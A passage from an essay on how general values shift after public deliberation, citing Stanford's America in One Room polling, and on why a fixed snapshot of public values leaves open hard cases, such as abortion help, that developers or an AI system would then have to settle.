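But general values can shift with circumstances too. In a later online event on elections, participants' support for the goal of "making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so" rose from 75% to 92%, then fell to 85% three months later, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50% to 65%, then fell to 58%. The broad goal moved about as much as the specific policy, and both kept a little over half of their increase.

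Kanwal and Tran note that general values shape broad patterns of choice without uniquely determining what people do. Two women might give equal weight to personal freedom and to protecting human life. One could believe that a fetus has the moral status of a person from conception, and the other that it gains that status late in pregnancy. They would then give identical answers to a values questionnaire but disagree about a six-week ban. An AI system could not work out from a snapshot of their values how to respond when a user in a state with a ban asks for help getting an abortion elsewhere.

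Someone would have to decide the cases that the snapshot leaves open. Developers could do it, but then their own views would decide the cases on which the public disagrees most. If the AI system decided what the public's values required in each new case, it would have considerable influence over the standard in practice, even though the record stayed fixed at 2022.
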